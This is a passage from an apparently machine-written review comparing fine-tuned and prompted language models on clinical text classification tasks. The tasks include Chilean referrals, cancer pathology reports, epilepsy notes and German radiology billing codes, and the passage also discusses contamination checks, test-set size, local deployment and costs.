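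Wu and colleagues tested for leakage by checking whether models could continue the test documents word for word. They cut each document off after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 tokens and asked the model for the next five tokens. If the model reproduced all five exactly at three or more of the cut-off points, they counted the document as potentially leaked. They report the results for the largest model in each family. Most tasks showed little sign of leakage, but the medical model Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical had elevated rates on HealthCareMagic-100k, a set of online consultations, and Me-LLaMA-70B had elevated rates on a dataset about medications and their side effects. Wu and colleagues state that developers had used some of these datasets for training.

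The test can miss contamination because it covers only a document's first 35 tokens, and a model may have learned from a document without being able to reproduce its opening. It can also give false positives when many notes begin with the same standard phrases. More importantly, it checks for memorization of the text, not the labels. A model trained on a note without its label has a much smaller advantage than one trained on both.

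Chen and colleagues describe no comparable test, although HoC and LitCovid are both public. Contamination would not overturn the main result on those two datasets, because it would have raised the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which still scored below the BioBERT-based systems. The true gap could only be wider. Contamination is a more serious concern for the medical examination questions, where GPT-4 did better.

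The risk grows as benchmarks get older. Wu and colleagues have put the open-access part of BRIDGE online, which helps other researchers repeat their tests but also makes the data more likely to end up in the training sets of later models. Datasets that require an access agreement are somewhat better protected. A hospital can largely avoid the problem by testing a model on its own recent, unpublished notes, labelled by its own staff.

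## Referral letters and pathology reports: how the number of labels changes the result

A hospital that labels some of its own notes to test a prompted model could label more and fine-tune a model. Whether this is worth the extra work depends on the crossover point, the number of labelled training texts at which a fine-tuned model overtakes a prompted one. Researchers measured it directly on epilepsy clinic notes and found that it lay between 140 and 420 notes. That figure does not apply to other tasks. With 1,000 labelled leukaemia reports, for example, two of three fine-tuned encoders were still no better than a prompted LLM.

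### Referrals on Chile's public waiting list

Patients in Chile's public health system who need a specialist join a waiting list, and each referral includes a free-text reason. *NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings* (Villena, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan, 2025) used these Spanish texts for two classification tasks. The first, prioritisation, is to identify whether a referral falls under a law that guarantees care for certain health problems within a set time. The second is to assign the referral to one of 48 specialties.

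Villena and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders of the same type, one pretrained on web pages in a hundred languages, one on Spanish web pages, and one on Spanish biomedical and clinical text. They also prompted the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with either no examples or five drawn at random from the training set.

They simulated three levels of data availability, which differ in the kind of data, not the number of labels. At the highest level, an institution has labelled referrals plus 3.4 million unlabelled ones, so it can continue pretraining an encoder on local text before fine-tuning it. At the middle level it has only the labelled referrals, and at the lowest it has neither and must rely on prompting. Where labels were available, the encoders in the table trained on all 1,701,582 labelled referrals for prioritisation and all 3,401,173 for specialty.

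| Data available | Method | Prioritisation, macro-F1 | Specialty, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled and unlabelled | Clinical encoder, further pretrained and fine-tuned | 88.85% | 53.85% |
| Labelled only | Clinical encoder, fine-tuned | 88.80% | 53.79% |
| None | Llama 3, five examples | 47.64% | 48.50% |
| None | Llama 2, five examples | 56.70% | 31.91% |
| None | Llama 3, no examples | 36.87% | 38.49% |
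| None | Llama 2, no examples | 6.49% | 31.41% |

The best fine-tuned encoder led the best prompted model by 32 points on prioritisation but only 5 on specialty, even though specialty is the harder task. One possible reason is that general medical knowledge helps a lot in choosing a specialty, since a patient with cataracts needs an eye doctor in any country, while prioritisation depends on a Chilean legal list, and five random examples can show at most five of its entries. Guessing at random between two labels gives an expected macro-F1 of between 33% and 50%, so Llama 3 did no better than guessing on prioritisation. Llama 2 scored only 6.49%, so either most of its replies were unusable or it nearly always chose the rarer label.

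Villena and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoders on increasing portions of the training data. On prioritisation, the encoders came close to their best score with a very small portion, so they must have overtaken prompting early. On specialty, their scores rose almost linearly with the amount of data. Llama 3 with five examples came close to the score the encoders reached with 3.4 million referrals, so the encoders may have needed a large share of those referrals to overtake it. The study does not report the crossover point for either task.

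Millions of referrals are too many to annotate by hand for a study, so these labels presumably came from the waiting-list records. A hospital whose records already contain the label it wants can fine-tune a model without paying for annotation.

### Cancer registry reports, with 40,000, 16,000 and 1,000 labels

Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *Small or Large?*, compared the two approaches on pathology reports from the British Columbia Cancer Registry in Canada. The task they call easy is to decide whether a report describes a tumour that the registry must record. The medium task is to choose one of 19 tumour groups, and the hard task is to choose among the six most common types of leukaemia.

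The prompted LLM was Mistral NeMo, which has 12 billion parameters and fits on an ordinary graphics card. Its prompt contained instructions but no examples. Two of the encoders, PathologyBERT and GatorTron, had medical pretraining, and RoBERTa did not. For the rows marked "further pretrained", Gondara and colleagues continued the encoder's pretraining on a million of the registry's reports before fine-tuning it.

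| | Reportable tumour | Tumour group | Leukaemia type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 2 | 19 | 6 |
| Training reports | 40,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| Test reports | 20,400 | 2,058 | 447 |
| Mistral NeMo, no examples | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| PathologyBERT, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa, further pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
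| GatorTron, further pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

On the two larger training sets, every fine-tuned encoder beat Mistral by at least 0.19 in macro-F1. On leukaemia, which had 1,000 training labels, Mistral scored 0.04 or 0.05 higher than RoBERTa and PathologyBERT, although according to the abstract, fine-tuned encoders "consistently outperformed" the LLM. That lead is small for a test of 447 reports, so it is safest to call this a tie. GatorTron, fine-tuned on the same labels, was clearly ahead.

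The encoders without further pretraining did worse as the training sets shrank, but the tasks changed as well, so the number of labels may not be the only cause. Fine-tuning on 1,000 of the 40,000 reports in the easy task would have separated the two effects. Also, the tasks that are hardest for an encoder with few labels are not always the hardest for an LLM. Mistral did better on the "hard" leukaemia task than on tumour groups, possibly because it had six options instead of 19. A larger LLM, or a few examples in the prompt, might have raised all three of its scores.

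### When further medical pretraining helps

Further pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. With 1,000 leukaemia reports, it raised RoBERTa's score by 0.10, enough to overtake Mistral, and GatorTron's by 0.11. With 40,000 reports, it raised RoBERTa's score by 0.01 and left GatorTron's unchanged. Encoders can learn a hospital's vocabulary from either unlabelled text or labelled examples, so further pretraining adds less when the labelled set is large.

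The Chilean results fit this pattern. With millions of labels, further pretraining changed the three encoders' classification scores by −0.85 to +0.65 points. On prioritisation, the general multilingual encoder scored 88.85% from fine-tuning alone, slightly above the clinical encoder's 88.80%, although Villena and colleagues write in their abstract that clinical models performed best across tasks. A third task, marking the names of diseases, drugs and other clinical entities, had only 7,987 training documents. On that task the multilingual encoder scored 11.09% and the clinical one 34.46%, and further pretraining added 0.70 to 2.79 points.

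*Empirical evaluation of language modeling to ascertain cancer outcomes* provides some further support. On imaging reports from cancer patients, a BERT model with both domain adaptation and fine-tuning gave the best results, while simpler models did well when they had a lot of training data.

Most hospitals have far more unlabelled text than labelled text, and they can use it for further pretraining, which reduces the number of labels a fine-tuned model needs to overtake a prompted one. On the Chilean referrals, this pretraining took only 9.75 hours on one graphics card, and the resulting encoder can be fine-tuned for many tasks.

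### Rare labels in breast cancer reports

In an influential paper, *A comparative study of large language model-based zero-shot inference*, Sushil, Zack and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 classified breast cancer pathology reports better than models trained on labelled reports. They used 769 reports labelled for 12 tasks, such as tumour grade, hormone receptor status and margin status (how close the tumour comes to the edge of the removed tissue), and trained models on 570 of them. On the 100 test reports, GPT-4 averaged a macro-F1 of 0.86 with no examples, while the best trained model, an LSTM (an older type of neural network), averaged 0.75.

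GPT-4 is now an old model, so the reason for its lead matters more than its score. Much of the lead seems to come from class imbalance, where some labels are far more common than others. In eight of the 12 tasks, the most common label was "unknown". If a label applies to 2% of reports, a training set of 570 contains about 11 examples of it. Cross-entropy loss is summed over all training reports, so a model can reduce it substantially by getting the common labels right, even if it does badly on the rare ones. Macro-F1 penalises those errors heavily. GPT-4 can work from the description of a rare label and needs no examples of it.

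GPT-4 was significantly better than the LSTM only on margin status, where the imbalance was large and some labels had few training examples. The number of examples of the rarest important label is therefore a better guide to whether fine-tuning will work than the total number of labelled texts. Sushil and colleagues suggest seeking out and annotating reports with rare labels, which would help more than adding the same number of random reports.

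The trained models' errors also suggest that they had too few training examples. One report listed 18 positive lymph nodes, but the LSTM put it in the category for one to three. Sushil and colleagues attribute errors like this to wording that differed from the training reports. GPT-4 had trouble with the annotators' conventions, such as when to answer "unknown" rather than that no lymph nodes were involved. It also sometimes reported a result from the patient's history as a new finding.

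The result is weak evidence against fine-tuned encoders in general. The encoder in the study, UCSF-BERT, averaged only 0.56, but it could process at most 512 tokens and the median report had 560 words, so it missed the end of more than half the reports. Prompting also did not work well with every LLM. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.55, and two open models scored 0.36 and 0.34.

### Clinical trials: 16 chosen examples against 1,700 labels

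The studies of referrals and pathology reports fine-tuned one kind of model and prompted another, so their results do not separate the effect of labels from the effect of the model. Kebdi, Longuépée and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Impact de l’affinage de modèles génératifs pour l’inférence en langue naturelle* by prompting and fine-tuning (with LoRA) the same two LLMs, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-4 (14 billion).

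The two English datasets, NLI4CT and NLI4PR, have two labels each. In NLI4CT, the model reads part of a breast cancer trial report and decides whether a statement follows from it or contradicts it. For example, one report lists three cases of liver toxicity and one of hypertension, which contradicts the statement that liver toxicity was ten times as common as hypertension. In NLI4PR, the model decides whether a patient meets a trial's entry criteria. The table gives the highest macro-F1 for each approach.

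| | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| NLI4CT, no examples | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| NLI4CT, two chosen examples | 71.0 | 77.3 |
| NLI4CT, fine-tuned | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| NLI4PR, no examples | 71.3 | 76.1 |
| NLI4PR, two chosen examples | 65.9 | 70.9 |
| NLI4PR, fine-tuned | 76.3 | 76.9 |

On NLI4CT, two well-chosen examples brought Phi-4 within 1.9 points of its fine-tuned score. The best method chose examples that matched the question in trial report section and question type (about one trial or comparing two). This takes only 16 labelled examples, one for each combination of four sections, two question types and two labels, compared with 1,700 for fine-tuning. Nearest-neighbour selection, which searches all 1,700, did slightly worse with Phi-4, at 75.3.

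On NLI4PR, Kebdi and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting was clearly less effective than fine-tuning. But with no examples, Phi-4 scored 62.9 with a more generic instruction and 76.1 when the prompt asked directly about the patient's eligibility. Its best fine-tuned score was only 0.8 higher, so better wording improved Phi-4's results on this dataset almost as much as fine-tuning did.

### A learning curve for epilepsy notes

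Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, measured how the accuracy of an encoder, Bio+ClinicalBERT, changed as they added labels. The task was to decide from a clinic note whether a patient with epilepsy had been seizure-free since the last visit or for the past year, whichever period was shorter. They fine-tuned the encoder on 0 to 700 notes, in steps of 70, and tested it on 300 others.

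The encoder's accuracy was 25% with no training notes and 84% with 700. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored about 76% without any examples. The encoder was less accurate than Llama 2 with 140 training notes or fewer, and significantly more accurate only with 420 or more. Between those sizes, neither model had a significant advantage.

The LLM's score depends on the prompt and the model. The 76% came from the best of four prompts, which supplied the date of the note in a simulated conversation. With a prompt that asked for a one-word answer, the LLM scored 62%, so the encoder would have overtaken it with fewer notes. A stronger LLM would score higher, and the encoder would need more notes to overtake it.

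The crossover also holds only for text like the training text. Epilepsy specialists wrote all 700 training notes. On notes by other neurologists, the encoder trained on all 700 scored 67%, while Llama 2 scored 76%.

Results from different studies do not form a smooth curve when ordered by training-set size. The scores below are for the best trained and best prompted model in each study. They are macro-F1, except for the epilepsy notes, where they are accuracy.

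| Training texts | Task | Trained | Prompted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 570 | Breast cancer reports | 0.75 | 0.86 | −0.11 |
| 700 | Epilepsy notes | 0.84 | 0.76 | +0.08 |
| 1,000 | Leukaemia type | 0.89 | 0.65 | +0.24 |
| 1,700 | Statements about trials | 0.79 | 0.77 | +0.02 |
| 16,000 | Tumour group | 0.85 | 0.54 | +0.31 |
| 40,000 | Reportable tumour | 0.97 | 0.76 | +0.21 |
| 1.7 million | Referral priority | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.32 |
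| 3.4 million | Referral specialty | 0.54 | 0.49 | +0.05 |

Trained models usually outperform prompted ones by a wider margin when there are over 10,000 labels, but referral specialty is a large exception. Below 2,000 labels, the differences range from −0.11 to +0.24, and much of that variation is due to the choice of models. The prompted model was GPT-4 in the first row and a much smaller LLM in the next three.

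Fine-tuning a modern LLM may need fewer labels than fine-tuning an encoder. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters matched a second human annotator after training on 100, 95, 43 and 72 reports from four collections. Each training run would have cost between $0.80 and $2.40. The researchers tried only a quarter, half or all of each training set, so the number of reports needed is approximate. Accuracy also depended on the learning rate (the size of each training step), averaging 89.3% at the best setting and 5.0% at one ten times higher.

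Adding more labels eventually brings smaller gains. *Autonomous International Classification of Diseases Coding Using Pretrained Language Models* reports that an encoder's performance at assigning diagnosis codes levelled off at about 500 training samples.

### The cost of the test set

Prompting requires no training set, but a hospital still needs labelled texts to choose a prompt (a validation set) and to check the final accuracy (a test set). With N training texts, V validation texts and T test texts, prompting requires V + T labels and fine-tuning requires N + V + T.

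V and T can be much larger than the number of examples in a few-shot prompt. In *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports*, the prompt contained six labelled reports, but the researchers used another 436 for validation and 828 for testing at their own and an outside hospital. Adding 420 training reports, the upper end of the crossover range for epilepsy notes, would have increased the labelling by a third. The validation reports were necessary because prompt changes raised one model's balanced accuracy (the average recall across classes) from 86.4% to 94.9%.

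Test labels can also take more work per text. In Sushil and colleagues' set of breast cancer reports, two cancer specialists in training labelled each of the 100 test reports, and three medical students labelled the 99 validation reports. A further reviewer settled disagreements. If every student read every validation report, these two sets took 497 readings, compared with 570 for the training set, where each report had one reader. Omitting the training set would then have saved just over half the reading.

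An LLM's replies can also need labelling. For each prompt that produced longer replies, Ojemann and colleagues sorted 600 of Llama 2's replies by hand to train and test a second model that converted replies into labels. This is quicker than reading clinic notes, but the "zero-shot" result still depended on manual work.

### Why small test sets blur the crossover

If a model labels a share p of n test texts correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 76% accuracy on 300 notes, it is 4.8 percentage points. A fine-tuned model's accuracy rises fairly slowly with more labels near the point where it matches the prompted model, so a small error in measured accuracy causes a large error in the estimated number of labels needed to reach that point.

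Suppose the encoder in the epilepsy study reached 76% at 280 notes, the middle of the uncertain range, and then improved in a straight line to 84% at 700, gaining about one point for every 52 notes. If Llama 2's true accuracy were 80.8% instead of 76%, the crossover would move from 280 notes to about 530. An unusually hard set of notes lowers both models' scores, so testing them on the same notes reduces this problem but does not remove it.

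Ojemann and colleagues' significance tests compared five training runs of the encoder with 15 random resamples of Llama 2's test results. These tests are not conclusive, because drawing more resamples would tend to lower the p-values without adding any new notes.

Kebdi and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the texts where one model is right and the other wrong. Of the 500 test items in NLI4CT, only fine-tuned Phi-4 was right on 56 and only few-shot Phi-4 was right on 43. The difference is 13 items, or 2.6 points (p = 0.227). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to +6.5 points, so fine-tuning could be slightly worse or usefully better. If the models kept disagreeing at the same rate, a 2.6-point gain from the 1,700 training labels would reach significance only with about 1,100 test items.

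Rare labels increase the uncertainty because a few reports can determine much of a macro-F1 score. Some of the breast cancer results also changed between versions of the study. GPT-4 was also significantly better on oestrogen receptor status in the preprint, *A comparative study of zero-shot inference with large language models*, which had 13 tasks, but not in the published version.

A team with no labels yet can start by labeling the test and validation sets, which it needs for either method, and try prompting first. It can then use the validation set to check whether fine-tuning is promising. With 500 validation reports, for example, it could train on 400, score the other 100, and repeat until each report has been scored by a model that wasn't trained on it. If the fine-tuned model already does as well as the prompted one after training on 400 reports, and is still improving as reports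 are added, labeling more reports is probably worthwhile.

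## Billing codes in German radiology reports

Billing records are another source of training labels, because hospital staff assign a code to every service they bill for. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) used the records of University Hospital Essen in Germany to fine-tune a small LLM, which they compared with ten prompted LLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek. The small model had a higher F1 than all ten on a sample of real reports, but a lower F1 than all ten after the researchers removed codes that depend on hospital practice rather than the text of the report.

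### The fee schedule and the training data

German doctors bill privately insured patients under the Gebührenordnung für Ärzte (GOÄ), a fee schedule that gives each service a number and a value in points. A chest X-ray in several planes is code 5137, worth 450 points. One examination can justify several codes, so assigning codes to a report is a multi-label task.

Some codes are surcharges. Code 5298 adds 25% of the basic fee when an X-ray is digital, or 112.5 points for the chest X-ray, according to the schedule published by Germany's justice ministry, the Bundesministerium der Justiz. It is the most frequent code in the Essen data, as Arzideh and colleagues note in their supplement, but radiologists have little reason to mention in a report that their equipment is digital.

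The dataset has 499,601 reports on 124,497 patients from 1999 to 2025, with 1,799,971 codes, or about 3.6 per report. There are 238 different codes, and a few are much more common than the rest. Arzideh and colleagues set aside the reports of 10% of the patients for testing. They used the rest to fine-tune MediPhi-Instruct, a Microsoft model with four billion parameters already trained on clinical text. They trained five versions on different parts of the data and combined them into an ensemble, which assigns a code if at least three of the five predict it.

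### Results on real and cleaned reports

For the comparison, Arzideh and colleagues drew 500 reports from the test set, excluding those that contained only standard wording for normal findings. They also made a cleaned version with 350 of them. The table shows the fine-tuned ensemble and six of the ten prompted models. Exact-set accuracy is the share of reports for which a model returned all the reference codes and no others. All figures are percentages, and those for prompted models are few-shot unless marked otherwise.

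| | Micro-F1, 500 reports, zero-shot | Micro-F1, 500 reports | Exact-set accuracy, 500 reports | Micro-F1, 350 cleaned | Exact-set accuracy, 350 cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediPhi ensemble, fine-tuned | – | 70.3 | 35.6 | 74.2 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 58.2 | 30.0 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11.0 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 89.5 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 50.5 | 40.8 | 87.2 | 82.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.1 | 49.1 | 43.6 | 84.0 | 81.1 |
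| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 49.1 | 39.2 | 84.3 | 79.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 45.1 | 37.8 | 80.8 | 74.0 |

The ensemble's 12-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 500 reports is too large to be chance. Their 95% confidence intervals, 67.3% to 73.3% for the ensemble and 55.3% to 61.1% for Gemini, do not overlap. GPT-5's 15-point lead on the cleaned reports is just as clear.

### Why cleaning changed the winner

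Arzideh and colleagues dropped 150 reports whose codes mainly followed the hospital's own surcharge rules. They also deleted 163 of the 586 codes in the reference labels because these were administrative surcharges with no counterpart in the report text. The 586 are presumably individual entries in the sample, since the whole dataset has only 238 different codes. If so, the deleted surcharges made up 28% of the entries.

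GPT-5's recall rose from 53.1% to 90.6% after the cleaning, so it could not have found many of the missed codes by reading the report. The fine-tuned models were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples with Essen's surcharges, so their advantage on the uncleaned reports came largely from learning local billing habits. This learning is useful to the hospital, which wants to bill its surcharges, but it is little evidence of how well a model understands radiology reports, and it may not transfer to a hospital with different habits.

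The cleaned comparison is also biased, but against the fine-tuned models. The ensemble's recall rose from 74.0% to 86.8%, but its precision fell slightly, from 66.9% to 64.8%. It probably kept returning the surcharges it had learned, which now counted as errors because they were no longer in the reference labels. Arzideh and colleagues also fine-tuned Ministral 3, a general-purpose model with eight billion parameters, on the same data, and its precision fell more, from 68.0% to 53.6%. They do not mention deleting surcharges from the models' answers as well, which would have made the test fairer.

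Cleaning also removed most of the MRI reports, which often carry surcharges, and left a larger share of X-rays. Both worked examples in the few-shot prompt were X-ray reports, and X-rays were already the prompted models' most consistent category. On the 500 reports, gpt-oss-120b scored 69.5% on X-rays but 21.5% on CT scans.

If surcharges follow fixed rules, a hospital may not need a language model to learn them. An ordinary program could add surcharge code 5298 alongside every digital X-ray code, and an LLM would then only need to find the codes that depend on the text. Arzideh and colleagues did not test this combination, so it is unclear how much of the ensemble's lead would remain.

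### Code definitions in the few-shot prompt

GPT-5's F1 on the 500 reports rose from 11.0% with the zero-shot prompt to 58.2% with the few-shot prompt. Besides two worked examples, the few-shot prompt contained official definitions of the codes, arranged by section of the fee schedule. It also named the most relevant sections and told the model to include services that a report only implied. Arzideh and colleagues did not test these additions separately, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the examples.

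The definitions probably mattered most, because two examples can cover only a handful of the 238 codes, and without definitions a model would have to rely on what it learned in training for the rest.

Some zero-shot scores may also reflect answers that kept listing codes long after they should have stopped. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 12.6% and a precision of about 0.1%, so it returned at least 80 times as many codes as the reference labels contained.

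An earlier study, *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024), tested how well models recall codes by giving them a code's description and asking for the code. They performed poorly. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B on more than 27,000 diagnosis and procedure codes from a year of care at Mount Sinai in New York. Mount Sinai cautioned that the task was artificial and that performance on real work could be worse.

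It could also be better, because a hospital can put the list of codes in the prompt. The study by Soroush and colleagues is good evidence that those four models, all now old, did not reliably remember codes, but it doesn't show whether a model can choose the right code from a list. Results on the cleaned Essen reports suggest that newer models often can.

ICD-10 has over 15,000 codes, far more than is practical to list in a prompt, which probably contributed to the low coding scores in BRIDGE. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model produced the right description with the wrong code number, and adds a verification step for such errors. A program uses the ICD-10 hierarchy to collect candidate codes, and the model then compares their descriptions with the clinical note and chooses among them.

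Fine-tuning can also teach a model the codes. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3 70B on synthetic notes raised its F1 on CPT codes, the American counterpart of the GOÄ, from 0.193 to 0.736. The test notes were synthetic too, so the score on real notes could be lower. The 0.193 baseline was zero-shot and may understate what prompting can do, since the prompted models in Essen did far better with definitions than with zero-shot prompting.

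### How a model can win on exact sets and lose on F1

Seven of the ten prompted models had a higher exact-set accuracy than the MediPhi ensemble on the 500 reports, although all ten had a lower micro-F1. Kimi K2 had the highest exact-set accuracy, 43.6%, with a micro-F1 of 49.1%. This can happen because exact-set accuracy is the share of reports with exactly the right set of codes, while micro-F1 is calculated from individual codes pooled across all reports. The following invented example has four reports with six reference codes.

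| Report | Reference codes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, one plane | 5135 | 5135 | 5135 |
| Chest, two planes | 5137 | 5137 | 5137, 5298 |
| Elbow | 5030 | 5030 | 5030, 5298 |
| Neck and lower back | 5100, 5105, 5298 | 5110 | 5100, 5105, 5298 |
| Exact-set accuracy | | 75% | 50% |
| Micro-F1 | | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Model A gets three reports right, but on the last one it returns a single wrong code (for an image of the whole spine) and misses all three correct ones. It has three true positives, one false positive and three false negatives, so its F1 is 6/10. Model B finds all six codes but adds an unwanted surcharge code to two reports, so half of its reports are wrong even though its F1 is higher, at 12/14.

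Exact-set accuracy matters more if the hospital sends bills without checking them, because one wrong code makes a bill wrong. F1 is more relevant if a person corrects every list, since deleting two surcharges is less work than looking up three missing codes. No model was accurate enough on the 500 reports for unchecked billing by either measure.

Some accuracy figures in the study seem to give credit for partly correct code lists instead of requiring an exact match. In the supplement, the five fine-tuned MediPhi models average 53.3% accuracy on the 500 reports, far above the ensemble's 35.6%, although their F1 is almost the same as the ensemble's. The 53.3% is almost exactly F1/(2 − F1), which equals TP/(TP + FP + FN) and so gives partial credit. The 77.2% accuracy that the abstract reports for the full test set may be of this kind too.

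### From 88.6% on all reports to 70.3% on the sample

The ensemble's F1 was 88.6% on the full test set of 50,126 reports and 70.3% on the 500. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the supplement describes the 88.6% as an average of each report's own F1, while the 70.3% matches the pooled calculation. But the single models' scores, which were pooled both times, differed by nearly as much, at 87.8% on the full set and 69.5% on the 500.

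The main cause is probably the choice of reports. Arzideh and colleagues left out reports made up entirely of standard normal wording, which are easy for a fine-tuned model because it has seen the same text with the same codes many times. The sample was also unusual in having only 1.2 codes per report, compared with 3.6 in the whole dataset, if the 586 codes are all that it contained. Anonymisation may also have lowered the score a little by making the text different from the training reports.

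The 88.6% figure is the better guide to how much of a hospital's routine billing the model could handle, while the 70.3% figure better reflects its performance on reports that vary. Arzideh and colleagues did not run the prompted models on the full test set, so it is unknown whether the fine-tuned model's lead would be larger or smaller on a normal day's reports.

### Reference labels that record past billing

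The reference labels in Essen are the codes staff billed, which the fee schedule does not always support. The supplement includes a sample report on a normal two-plane chest X-ray, labelled with codes 5137 and 5139. Code 5139 is for an image of part of the chest organs. Under the fee schedule, a doctor who charges it alongside 5137 must justify this on the bill, and nothing in the sample report mentions a separate image. Staff may have recorded a reason elsewhere, or they may have billed the two codes together out of habit. A prompted model that returned only 5137 would be consistent with the text, but its recall for the report would be 50%.

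Omitted codes are also a problem. Arzideh and colleagues cite an American study in which two experienced physicians coded only 82% of encounters correctly at first and tended to leave codes out. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* cites human error rates of up to 20%. If staff in Essen also missed codes, a model that correctly assigns a missing code is marked wrong, and a model fine-tuned on the records learns to leave it out. Arzideh and colleagues consider recall the most important measure because missed codes cost the hospital money, but recall measured against old bills does not account for services that the hospital never billed.

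Billing codes can also mislead researchers who want to know what was wrong with a patient. *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation* reports that billing coders in German hospitals try to combine ICD-10 codes to get the best payment, and that different staff code tumours for medical records. A model could therefore reproduce billing labels perfectly and still be poor at finding patients with a disease.

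A hospital could estimate how much of a model's measured error comes from wrong labels by having experts recode a few hundred reports using only the text and the fee schedule. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* used a similar test set, for which two experts coded each outpatient note and then resolved their differences. In Essen, such a test set would also show whether the fine-tuned model reads reports as well as GPT-5 does once surcharges no longer affect the scores.

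Germany's medical association and private health insurers want a new GOÄ fee schedule to replace the old one on a single day, with a target date of 1 January 2028, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *PKV und BÄK* (2026). The change would make a model fine-tuned on codes from past bills out of date, and at first there would be no bills under the new schedule to retrain it on, but a hospital could give a prompted model the new definitions on the first day.

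### Data protection and running models locally

To comply with European data protection law (the GDPR), Arzideh and colleagues removed identifying details from the 500 reports with software, then checked every report by hand before sending them to outside services. Checking half a million reports this way would hardly be feasible. A fine-tuned model that runs inside the hospital avoids the problem, and theirs needed only one Nvidia H100 graphics processor for training and use. Privacy rules also prevented them from publishing the model's weights, so another hospital would have to train its own.

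Hospitals can also keep their data in-house without fine-tuning a model. In the Essen study, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-120b and a large Qwen3 model all ran locally. Llama was about five points behind GPT-5 on the cleaned reports and about nine points behind on the uncleaned ones. The gap is smaller in some other studies. In *Who labels best?*, a local model with ten billion parameters and GPT-4.1-mini both labelled CT reports with an F1 of 0.98. The University of Bonn (2025) also reported that commercial models had no advantage over local ones in structuring radiology findings.

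Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026), in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, describe how University Hospital Bonn got permission to process reports that include patients' names. The hospital ran DeepSeek-R1 on a single server with eight graphics processors. The information security officer carried out a live audit, and the data protection officer allowed chats to be stored for no more than 30 days. The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use was voluntary and that nobody used the system to monitor staff. Users had to complete a training course. Nowak and colleagues stress that a local model is not automatically secure, because model files and other outside software can contain malicious code, so their system blocks connections to the internet. It now serves a hospital with more than 10,000 employees.

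### Costs

Arzideh and colleagues also count the absence of per-token fees as an advantage of the local model. Those fees are now low. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest current model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. By the end of October, its successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost $0.10 and $0.50, and the most expensive model, GPT-6 Astra, cost $10 and $50, according to Morph's *OpenAI API Pricing (2026)* (2026).

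If each request uses 10,000 input tokens, mostly for code definitions, and 500 output tokens, a report costs about 0.13 cents with GPT-6 Luna and 12.5 cents with GPT-6 Astra. For 20,000 reports a year, slightly more than the yearly average in the Essen dataset, the total would be about $25 with Luna and $2,500 with Astra.

In *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of filling in 14 fields for each of 2,923 CT reports in Heidelberg. Radiologists took about 40 seconds per report, which cost 42 euro cents in labour. The most efficient local models cost 0.03 to 0.08 cents per report, and GPT-4.1-mini cost 0.18 cents. The local figures include only electricity, not the computer or the people who maintain it, so they do not show that local models are cheaper overall.

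If checking a billing list also took 40 seconds at that wage, checking 20,000 reports would cost €8,400, more than three times the bill for GPT-6 Astra. Manually checking reports for remaining names before they leave the hospital would add to this cost, and anyone reading the whole report for names could assign the codes at the same time. The model's price therefore matters less than how much staff time it saves.

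Radiologists in Bonn who tried DeepSeek-R1 for ICD-10 coding rated its potential at a median of 9 out of 10 but its time savings at only 3.5, because checking the suggested codes took about as much effort as looking them up. Only nine people used the coding function, during a one-week trial, and they worked through a chat window. Software that fills in the codes before a billing clerk opens the report might save more time.

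## Findings and errors in imaging reports

Staff in Essen often billed for things that the report did not mention. Identifying the findings that a radiologist describes is easier because the answer is nearly always in the text, and prompted LLMs do it well even without examples. Finding mistakes in a report is harder because the model has to detect that two sentences contradict each other or that something is missing.

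### Findings in bone X-ray reports

In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* (Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o filled in a form for each German X-ray report on a clavicle, elbow or thumb. The form listed 25 to 29 findings, such as fractures, joint degeneration and swelling, and GPT-4o marked each one true, false or uncertain. The prompt included hedging words such as "possibly" and "suspected" but no example reports.

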